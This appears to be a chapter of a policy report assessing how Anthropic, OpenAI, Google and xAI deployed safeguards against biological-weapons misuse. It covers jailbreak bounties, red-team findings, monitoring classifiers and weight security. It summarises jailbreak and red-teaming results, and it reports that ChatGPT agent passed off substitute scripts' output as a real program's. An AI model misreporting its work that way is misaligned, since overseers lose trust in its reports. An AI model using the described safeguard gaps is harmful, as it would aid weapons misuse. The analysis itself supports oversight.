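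A later version did less well in a public challenge. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) records that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and that four of them did so on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours each on average, and none took fewer than 33. So a skilled and persistent person could beat that version, but the four had feedback on each attempt, which a real attacker would not have.

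The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller than the versions that people had attacked, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless questions. The company warned that they might be less robust as a result. The release candidate did well in automated tests, blocking 99.7 percent of about 10,000 prompts that combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. It also blocked 98.3 percent of a collection of successful attacks from the earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1 percent for the prototype that had withstood the 3,000 hours of attacks. Because these tests used known attacks, they provide little evidence of how well the classifiers would block new jailbreaks.

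Anthropic also ran a trial to see how much a successful jailbreak would help. It divided 24 people with science or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model and an expert's working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. The jailbreak seems to have made the model's answers worse. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as harmless.

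### What happens when someone gets through

Anthropic expected attackers to find jailbreaks, so it added several other safeguards around the classifiers. More powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, when speed and computing use matter less. They can't stop an answer that a user has already received, but they can reveal new jailbreaks. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account credentials. The bounty programme pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.

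Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations of it and train a new classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, training on the first half cut the success rate of the second half from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building the new classifier took under an hour and checking it took another hour or two, but adding it to the product could take days. More fundamental weaknesses could take weeks or months to fix.

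Some researchers have a legitimate need for answers that the classifiers block, so Anthropic's policy allowed exemptions. Before granting one, Anthropic checked that the organisation was genuine, kept its systems secure and had followed the usage rules. It could also switch the classifiers back on.

Even with all these layers, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on up to 10–20% of days, which could mean 6 to 12 days over a two-month project. The company considered this tolerable because it believed an attacker would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months, and because most jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. But one day of access might be enough for someone who could get a good enough plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility and said it could not confidently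 judge how likely it was.

### Protecting the weights

ASL-3 also required better security for model weights, and Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights now needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Company computers would run only approved software.

The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are an enormous file, so slowing the transfer makes a thief easier to catch. In a hypothetical example, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy at one megabyte a second. In May 2025 this control was still preliminary, and Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until copying the weights undetected would be very difficult. It was also still reducing the number of exceptions to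 its other controls.

The security standard did not cover targeted attacks by states, or theft by employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic had revised the standard's terms on insiders eight days before the launch. It had expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its staff to work on security and reported 5.2 percent, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

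Anthropic did well on the second of the five tests, whether the promised safeguards were in place at release. Opus 4 launched with classifiers, monitoring, a bounty programme and new security controls. Whether these were good enough is less certain, because Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had met it. Its interpretation was reasonable in one respect, because when it made the promise, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and no developer could have guaranteed perfect protection. But the company acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible, which would have required it to guard against less likely routes to a weapon as well.

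### What the safeguards did not cover

The CBRN-3 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic's announcement described classifiers trained on CBRN material in general, so a reader could easily have missed this. Anthropic disclosed the restriction in a footnote to the longer report and said it was considering extending them to some other threats. For chemical weapons, it relied on ordinary refusal training and some further measures that it did not describe. It ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on tests by the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

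Concentrating on biology made sense because a pandemic could kill far more people than most chemical attacks. But the policy promised the same ASL-3 standard for all four kinds of weapon, and this focus left weaker protection against the other three.

Anthropic also did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. Blocking these would have inconvenienced many legitimate users and hardly slowed an attacker with a search engine. The narrow scope also gave most people little reason to look for jailbreaks, because the classifiers rarely got in their way. A more serious gap is that Anthropic was less confident in its protection against weapons developed by routes it had not studied. Because it kept the routes it did study secret, most outside experts cannot judge whether it chose the right ones.

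The fourth test is whether the safeguards covered every product with the dangerous capability. Customers could use Opus 4 through Claude's website, Anthropic's programming interface, and the cloud services of Amazon and Google, according to Anthropic's summary of the release. The company reported using consistent classifiers and the same exemption rules in all of these places, with some technical differences in monitoring and patching. It kept the documentation for its partners' services confidential.

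Sonnet 4 was released the same day as Opus 4, and customers could use it in the same places without the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had covered every product it needed to if it was right that Sonnet 4 lacked the dangerous capability, but if it was wrong, an attacker blocked by the classifiers on Opus 4 could have switched to Sonnet 4.

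## How did OpenAI treat its agent products?

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High capability in biology. ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did so as a precaution. But it had already released deep research and o3 with warnings that its models were close to the High threshold, and ChatGPT agent did only slightly better than o3 on most published tests.

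OpenAI classified its main products in biology as follows:

| Product | Date of system card | Classification | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 25 February 2025 | Medium | Helps experts; "on the cusp" of helping novices |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Below High | The same |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Treated as High | Small gains may add up to a crossing |
| GPT-5 (its "thinking" model) | 7 August 2025 | Treated as High | Still "on the cusp", but OpenAI wanted to be ready for later updates |
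| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Treated as High | The same treatment as other GPT-5 models |

### The products that stayed below the threshold

Deep research ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had adapted for browsing. OpenAI launched it for Pro subscribers in early February and published the system card about three weeks later. OpenAI had tested the product before launch and tested it further during those weeks, but outsiders could use it in that time without being able to read its safety case.

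OpenAI rated deep research Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Under the rule OpenAI followed at the time, a High rating after safeguards would have blocked the launch.

o3 followed on 16 April, a day after the new framework. In that framework OpenAI stated that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks. OpenAI (2025), in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, reported that its Safety Advisory Group had placed both models below High. The company therefore did not have to write a Safeguards Report, the internal document that sets out why its safeguards are sufficient. It repeated the February warning almost word for word.

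Some of the tests behind this decision had already become too easy to be of much use. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40 percent. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, o3 scored above 63 percent, a level that only the top fifth of PhD-level experts reached, but below the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, a version of o3 with browsing and without refusals narrowly beat the median expert, who scored 42 percent. OpenAI later lowered o3's score after doing more to exclude answers that the model could have found online.

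OpenAI gave o3 extra protection with a new monitor, a reasoning model that could block dangerous answers about biology. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had spent about 1,000 hours producing 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI replayed these conversations and found that the monitor would have blocked all but four. However, a real attacker would change tactics after being blocked, which the replay could not test.

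On 18 June OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach High, and promised not to release such a model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks. That could mean delaying a launch or turning off features, "even if it disappoints users". OpenAI told Axios it needed "near perfection" in catching dangerous requests.

### What the tests of ChatGPT agent found

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows that the agent performed much like o3 on most of the company's own tests. It did no better than earlier models on virology questions. Its score on laboratory protocols was the highest so far but still below the median expert's. Specialists from the firm Signature Science found that it could summarise published work on modified pathogens but gave no significant help in designing new ones beyond what existing resources offered.

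The clearest gain came in a test by eight members of SecureBio, who used a version of the agent without refusals. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks but better at those that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent got 4 right, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

Ten questions is a small sample, and SecureBio had deliberately chosen ones that o3 usually got wrong. An agent with o3's average chance of 15 percent on each question would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. The improvement was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

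SecureBio's other results were mixed. The agent failed the 15 hard virology questions, as o3 had. During testing it began giving quick answers with little research, and it did worse than o3 on two other sets of questions. It partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, getting past an error that had stopped earlier models. When it could not install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's.

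OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They found it close to an expert at answering questions, but less reliable at operating tools. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they had the laboratory experience to judge its advice. It still made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts thought the main threat was a resourceful novice who kept trying.

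These ratings don't show whether the model had crossed the threshold, which concerns novices with basic relevant training. A graduate student with laboratory experience is more skilled than such a novice, and the experts thought someone with only an undergraduate's knowledge of biology would still need practical skills that the agent could not provide.

OpenAI justified its decision by looking at the whole series of models. "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor", it wrote, but together such steps could carry a model across the threshold. This reasoning closes a loophole, since a company that compares each model only with the one before could move far past a threshold without ever finding a launch that crossed it. But it doesn't explain why the precaution should start with ChatGPT agent and not with an earlier model.

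### How the safeguards work

OpenAI divided risky biology into three categories and trained the agent to respond differently to each:

- Weaponisation covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. The agent should always refuse.
- High-risk dual use covers detailed help with designing, growing or modifying an agent that can reproduce itself. Vaccine researchers may need this too. The agent should give only general answers.
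- Low-risk dual use covers scientific explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work. The agent can answer.

To measure the training alone, OpenAI used prompts that red teamers with relevant PhDs had written to draw out forbidden answers, as well as difficult prompts resembling those of real users. The shares of safe answers, from the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, were:

| Model | Expert red teamers' prompts | Prompts resembling real use |
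|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.9% | 90.5% |
| o3 | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 92.1% | 95.7% |

At launch, OpenAI compared the agent only with o4-mini, which made the improvement on the experts' prompts look like 10 percentage points. The improvement over o3, which is in the same family as the agent, was 5 points.

Two further models check every user message, every call the agent makes to outside tools and every final answer. A fast classifier picks out biology-related content and passes it to a slower reasoning monitor, which sorts it into a category and determines whether the user may see it. The fast classifier caught 96 percent of biology content. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content, and about 35 percent of what it flagged was not in a forbidden category. OpenAI accepted these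 false alarms to catch more real threats.

The training failed on 12.1 percent of the experts' prompts. If the two checking models failed independently of the training and of each other, roughly 2.4 percent of such prompts would still get a dangerous answer. The real figure could be higher, because one good jailbreak may defeat several layers, or lower, because OpenAI chose unusually hard examples for the monitor. Either way, the filters alone did not provide the "near perfection" that OpenAI had called for in June.

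OpenAI therefore also relied on catching people who kept trying. Like Anthropic, it believed that an attacker would need help over weeks or months. Automated systems and human reviewers look for these repeated attempts, and OpenAI can ban the users responsible and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. In a trial with two days of red-team traffic, the system flagged every active tester and staff banned their accounts. Stein-Perlman, reviewing the system card a week after the launch, doubted that bans would work against attackers who could use several accounts. OpenAI had measures against returning users, but the system card includes no test results for them.

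OpenAI ran a bug bounty after launch, inviting selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, and a separate team had to fix whatever they found. OpenAI also planned a trusted access programme to give vetted researchers detailed answers on dual-use biology while keeping the block on weaponisation. It was still building this programme when it released GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access to the model for trusted developers working on pandemic preparedness.

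The High threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, but OpenAI concentrated on biology, as Anthropic had. It used its biological tests as indicators for the whole category. The classifier it described screens for biological content, and the system card describes no equivalent for chemistry.

### What outside testers found

Sixteen red teamers with relevant PhDs attacked early versions of the agent's safeguards. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed the problems or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. In 25 other cases the testers thought the agent had been too cautious.

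The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing OpenAI's agent and found three ways past some of its defences, but none past all of them. It considered the agent more resistant than comparable models. It also warned that the safety system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine the other defences.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing, its staff discovered seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had given them information that ordinary attackers lack, including the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI fixed all seven before launch, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The publication knew of no earlier case of a government body directly making a model safer. When OpenAI published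 the system card, it still planned to send the institute the updated system for further testing.

These findings show that outside testing improved the product. They are less useful for estimating how safe it was at launch because, as Stein-Perlman pointed out, nobody knew how hard it would be to find new vulnerabilities after OpenAI fixed the old ones.

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, mostly people with science or technical backgrounds outside biology. They answered questions about two dangerous agents, abrin and anthrax, with and without ChatGPT agent, which had its safeguards on. The average score on abrin was 44.7 percent without ChatGPT agent and 50.5 percent with it, and on anthrax it was 37.8 percent without and 36.9 percent with. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Because the safeguards were on, the result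 is weak evidence of how much an unguarded model would help.

ChatGPT agent does well on the second test of a kept promise, whether the safeguards were in place at release. Its trained refusals, monitoring and account checks applied from the first day. The framework required that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which was for OpenAI's own advisory group and leadership to judge.

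### GPT-5 and access for other businesses

Three weeks later OpenAI applied the same classification to GPT-5's thinking model. This launch was harder to protect because OpenAI also sold the model through its API, which other businesses use to build their own products. It had not done this before with a model it treated as High. OpenAI may not know who is using a customer's app, so banning the customer could cut off many innocent people, while not banning it could let an attacker continue.

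OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a new identifier that lets a business distinguish its individual users. If OpenAI detects repeated dangerous requests, it can recommend that the business use the identifier, and it can revoke the business's access if the business refuses. Once the identifier is in use, OpenAI can block a suspicious user or hold back answers to that user until the monitor has checked them. OpenAI has agreed not to store some business customers' data, but it still screens their answers for biological and chemical risks.

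In the main test of the API, 19 biologists with PhDs spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks and reported 46. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and concluded that the monitor would have blocked those. On a public platform run by the company Gray Swan, red teamers made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1 percent. OpenAI checked 60 examples, found that the monitor would have blocked 58, and judged that the other two were not real failures.

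The UK institute again got further, finding a jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still fixing the flaw when it published the system card on launch day. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban. That may be true, but GPT-5 still launched with a known gap in its filters, and OpenAI was relying on account enforcement to cover it.

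Coverage also varied within the GPT-5 family. OpenAI monitored all traffic to the thinking model and its smaller "mini" version. It did not list the fast model that answers most ordinary questions, or the smallest version for developers, as having this protection. This is consistent with the framework if those models lacked the dangerous capability, just as Anthropic's treatment of Claude Sonnet 4 was.

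### Did OpenAI act early or late?

OpenAI applied safeguards earlier than its own framework required, since the framework did not treat uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a risk threshold as a crossing. For GPT-5, its main reason was to prepare for future updates that might be more capable. Transformer reported that Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said publicly that releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

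But the first test asks whether a company acted once its evidence stopped supporting a "no", and here the case for calling OpenAI late is strong. SecureBio's results for GPT-5 were very close to those for o3, which OpenAI had kept below High in April:

| SecureBio test | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
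| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| Hardest biology questions | 44.1% | 47.6% | Not given |

OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" in both April and August, but it applied the High classification only in August. If GPT-5 deserved the precaution, o3 seems to have deserved it too. Stein-Perlman made a similar objection in July, noting that o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties and that OpenAI had never explained why it thought the model gave no meaningful uplift. Under Anthropic's burden of proof, OpenAI would probably have had to apply the stronger safeguards to o3.

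One possible defence is that ChatGPT agent could do something new, but SecureBio's published results don't show how much the agent added to what deep research could already do, because SecureBio compared it mainly with o3. SecureBio thought the agent's ability to gather and analyse many sources would be particularly useful to an attacker. However, deep research had been doing multi-step research on the web since February, and OpenAI built the agent partly from that product.

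A better defence is that o3 had a monitor from the start, and by June OpenAI had put early versions of its full set of protections on o3 and many other models. This makes the delay less serious, but OpenAI had not formally found that o3's safeguards were sufficient. The UK institute also began its tests on o3 with an earlier version of the safeguards, and that series of tests produced the seven universal attacks. The early protections may have been much weaker than the replay of 309 conversations suggested.

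The timing is also consistent with OpenAI waiting to declare the threshold until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI wrote in June that its experience with models such as o3 had helped it improve its monitoring and "work out the kinks" in human review. It published nothing showing that readiness affected the classification of o3. If readiness did affect it, OpenAI reversed the order of an if-then commitment, in which reaching the threshold should trigger the safeguards.

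On the published evidence, OpenAI should have invoked the threshold with o3, three months before it did. This is not certain, because none of these tests shows what a novice could achieve in a laboratory. But OpenAI faced the same uncertainty in July and August, and treated it then as a reason for caution.

### Security that outsiders could not check

OpenAI described how it protected ChatGPT agent's weights in a short passage that listed access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and dedicated security teams. It gave no measurements and did not explain how these controls met the High standard.

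Stein-Perlman called the passage "vacuous". OpenAI wrote that it had activated the safeguards associated with High capability, but he thought it was unclear whether these included security. Even a clear claim would have meant little, because the standard was too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove the claim. Anthropic had also judged its own security, but it had at least described specific controls. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for GPT-5 and again for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The GPT-5.3-Codex version still refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent".

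This criticism means that outsiders can't assess the security half of the promise, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's security was poor. Stein-Perlman was more favourable about OpenAI's work on misuse, judging its work on ChatGPT agent to be similar in quality to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, although he thought Anthropic was better in other ways. He also saw the launch as a turning point, because OpenAI was now claiming that a product was safe thanks to its safeguards and not just because the model was too weak to be dangerous.

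### The Codex models

OpenAI kept the biological classification for its later coding agents. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats the model as High in biology, like the other GPT-5 models, and applies the same safeguards. The model scored about as well as its predecessors on the biological tests and remained below the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols. The precaution had become routine, although OpenAI could have tried to argue that a product used mainly to write software needed less biological protection.

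GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. This reasoning is closer to Anthropic's rule than OpenAI's April 2025 framework was. The decision led to the first public dispute under SB 53 over whether OpenAI had broken its framework. SB 53, a Californian law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

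The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required at this level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The complaint was about safeguards against misalignment, meaning that the model might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, not about biology. OpenAI denied any violation. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

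OpenAI conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. It also had no robust test of whether a model could work independently over long periods, so it had to rely on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but called for a stronger version in August 2026, a month after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026).

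## What did Google, xAI, Meta and the open-weight developers do?

Two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Google released a model and, like OpenAI, added precautionary safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous biological abilities. xAI had launched Grok 4 a few weeks earlier, and it seems to have published its safety report and added its biological filters only after the release. Meta and the leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, which rules out most of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI relied on.

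### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), dated 4 February, sets capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". A model reaches the one for weapons, CBRN Uplift Level 1, if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties, compared with what they could do without generative AI. In a post about the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) promised to prepare safeguards for any model that reached a misuse threshold, along with a safety case, a reviewable argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

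Google runs its tests at intervals, so it also sets an alert threshold well below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that nothing it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

Google had separately promised to publish what it found. At the White House in July 2023 it agreed to issue a report with every major release that advanced the state of the art, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly publish them, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. It made similar promises to the G7 countries that year and in Seoul in 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first big test of these promises in 2025:

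- 25 March: Google released the model, labelled "experimental", without a safety report.
- 16 April: Google published the first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It listed evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework among the tests it had done, but gave no results from them.
- 28 April: Google added the missing results, according to TIME.
- 9 May: Google updated the card again, with the biological findings included.

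Google attributed the gap to the model's "experimental" label. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that such releases were limited trials and that a report would follow with the full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

Google denied breaking any commitment and said it had tested the model before release, which outsiders could not verify. If it did, it kept the more important part of its promise, the testing, but was late in publishing the results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, thought the first model card's lack of detail suggested that Google had not finished testing, though he allowed that it might be withholding the results (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

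The clearest breach concerned outside testing. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing their models. Fortune asked Google in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. A briefing by the campaign group PauseAI, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, calls this silence an explicit violation, and 60 British parliamentarians made a similar complaint in an open letter in August. Google told TIME only then that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute after the release, so the institute's findings could not have affected the decision to launch.

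According to Google, the delay did not hide a missing biological safeguard, because the model had not reached the critical level. Google reported in the May card that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accurate and detailed technical help that could lower barriers at several stages of an attack, but that it did not consistently get a low-resourced attacker through the hardest steps.

Google added that users could already have obtained much of the same material from Gemini 2.0. This argument is weak under Google's own definition, which compares the model with having no generative AI. In July, OpenAI would reject this kind of model-by-model comparison when it treated ChatGPT agent as High.

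### The early warning on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google also wrote in the May card that models it developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach the biological threshold. On 1 August, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the new model had set off the CBRN alert and that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level itself.

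The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight from Google and seven from outside. They worked through specific attack scenarios, considering everything a low-resourced attacker would need. Google then asked them how much more likely the attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about the attacker's chances without the model, but they estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google did not publish the estimates.

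The other results supported the same conclusion, but less strongly. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test that Google reported. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed, and some were potentially usable, but it still did not complete all the key steps. Outside testing groups, which had only interim results at launch, found some actionable technical ability, along with mistakes that only an expert would notice.

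Fifteen expert opinions are weaker evidence than Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial, but they were a reasonable basis for a precaution. Google acted on them without waiting for its final assessment. Google's framework required the full mitigation process only for models that had reached the critical level.

The safeguards at launch were of the same general kind as OpenAI's:

- Google added measures in the model and the surrounding system to prevent dangerous answers, and it limited how much each person could use the model.
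- An automated system reviewed past conversations for misuse and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers, including weapons specialists.
- Google could disable the accounts of serious offenders.
- Red teams tried to break the safeguards, including with universal jailbreaks.

Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. Google reported that security for its model weights met the second of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which was the level its framework required.

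Google published almost nothing about how well its safeguards worked. It did not report what share of dangerous requests it blocked or how many jailbreaks its red teams had found. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay comparing the developers' reports, points out that Google did not specify whether it used classifiers to block bad answers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released enough figures for outsiders to find weaknesses in them. Google's safeguards may have been just as good, but outsiders had too little information to check.

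In this episode, the alert system also gave Google no time to prepare. Google had designed the alert thresholds to give warning "well before" a model reached a critical level, but in biology, the first Gemini model to set off the alert was also the first that Google could not place below the critical level. Google's practice of testing outside the regular schedule worked better. It tests any model that looks like an exceptional jump in ability, and it ran the full set of evaluations on Deep Think for that reason.

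Google described the extra safeguards only for Deep Think. Gemini 2.5 Pro remained available with ordinary safeguards, much as Claude Sonnet 4 did alongside Claude Opus 4. This is defensible if the weaker model was below the threshold, but the evidence for that came from the spring tests, before Google ran its more focused exercise with the 15 experts.

### xAI and Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had promised much less than Google. In February 2025 xAI (2025) issued a draft risk management framework in which it stated an intention to build "adequate safeguards" into its Grok models before releasing them to the general public. The draft defined safeguards as adequate only if Grok's scores on certain tests stayed within set thresholds. It then left the thresholds blank, giving "X%" for each and an example, such as 15 percent on a test of practical virology.

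xAI's draft safety framework covered only models "not currently in development", which may have exempted Grok 4. The draft also promised an updated version within three months. xAI missed that 10 May deadline, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project, as reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). xAI then released Grok 4 without a finished framework or a safety report.

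xAI's own report on Grok 4 gives no release date, but Microsoft's *Grok 4* page, in its catalogue of models for business customers, gives 9 July. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no testing and said it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, recounts. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival Anthropic, asked which tests they were and whether the results called for more safeguards.

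The answer to his second question turned out to be yes. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. (TIME reported at the end of August that xAI had still not published a report, so the card may have appeared somewhat later than its date.) xAI described Grok 4's "expert-level biology capabilities" as its area of highest concern. These were the scores with the safeguards removed, for the version sold to businesses and the one on xAI's website:

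| Test | Human experts | Grok 4 for businesses | Grok 4 on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory questions) | 22.1% | 60% | 71% |
| BioLP-bench (finding the error in a laboratory protocol) | 38.4% | 47% | 44% |
| WMDP-Bio (multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge) | Not given | 87% | 88% |

The virology comparison is inexact because xAI used only the questions without images, while the experts' average comes from the full test. The last row means little because GPT-4, a model from 2023, had already scored 82 percent. Even so, Grok 4 outperformed the specialists on two of the three tests, by a very large margin in virology. Anthropic and OpenAI had both started to apply stronger safeguards after seeing results no more alarming than these on similar tests.

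xAI drew the same conclusion in the card. It wrote that because of Grok 4's biological abilities it had put narrow filters against biological weapons on all its products, with similar filters for chemical weapons. It did not write when. An outside tester who had criticised the model's lack of safeguards noted in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* that basic keyword filters covering biology had been added by 15 July, and that they did not stop the methods the tester had used. If that is right, Grok 4 was on sale for several days without a safeguard that xAI itself came to consider necessary.

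xAI also reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests in the company's test, and about 1 percent when the request came with a jailbreak. Microsoft found Grok 4 less aligned than the comparable models it offered, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests, which makes xAI's results hard to accept as a general description of the model. The two companies may have tested different versions and different kinds of request. xAI's figures describe the model in August, after the company had added instructions on which requests to decline and a warning about jailbreaks.

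### What xAI's finished framework requires

The finished framework has the same date as the model card. In it, xAI (2025) replaced the blank thresholds with one number for biology and chemistry. A system is acceptable for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal test that the company developed with SecureBio. The restricted topics follow the steps an attacker would need, from planning and evading supply controls to acquiring materials and doing laboratory work. Filters monitor conversations for these topics and return a short refusal.

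Unlike the if-then commitments of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, xAI's promise has no capability threshold. The limit of 1 in 20 is the same for weak and strong models, so xAI cannot delay its safeguards by arguing that a model is not yet dangerous. But the limit also does not become stricter as models improve, and a safeguard failure that hardly matters in a weak model may matter a great deal in one that outscores virologists.

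The standard is also loose for anyone who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, a person who kept rephrasing the question would have a better than even chance of getting one within 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and xAI may ban a persistent user. But the framework does not specify whether the test questions include jailbreaks.

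xAI deserves some credit for openness about the topics. It published its list of restricted steps, while Anthropic keeps the equivalent secret, so outside experts can judge whether xAI has chosen the right ones. The rest of the framework leaves the company a lot of room. xAI may answer restricted questions from trusted users, a group that can include large business customers, and it may release a model if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risk shown by a particular test. Discretion of this kind was common in the twelve companies' frameworks that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed. On weight security, xAI stated that its protections were sufficient to stop a motivated thief who was not working for a state, and gave no details.

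xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, again lists input filters for biological and chemical weapons. xAI adopted its safeguards late but kept them, and there is little public evidence of how well they work.

### Why classifiers and bans cannot protect a downloaded model

When someone sends ChatGPT or Claude a dangerous question, the classifiers that might block it run on the company's or a cloud partner's computers, so the user can't switch them off. The company can also see repeated attempts, close the account and fix a weakness for everyone at once.

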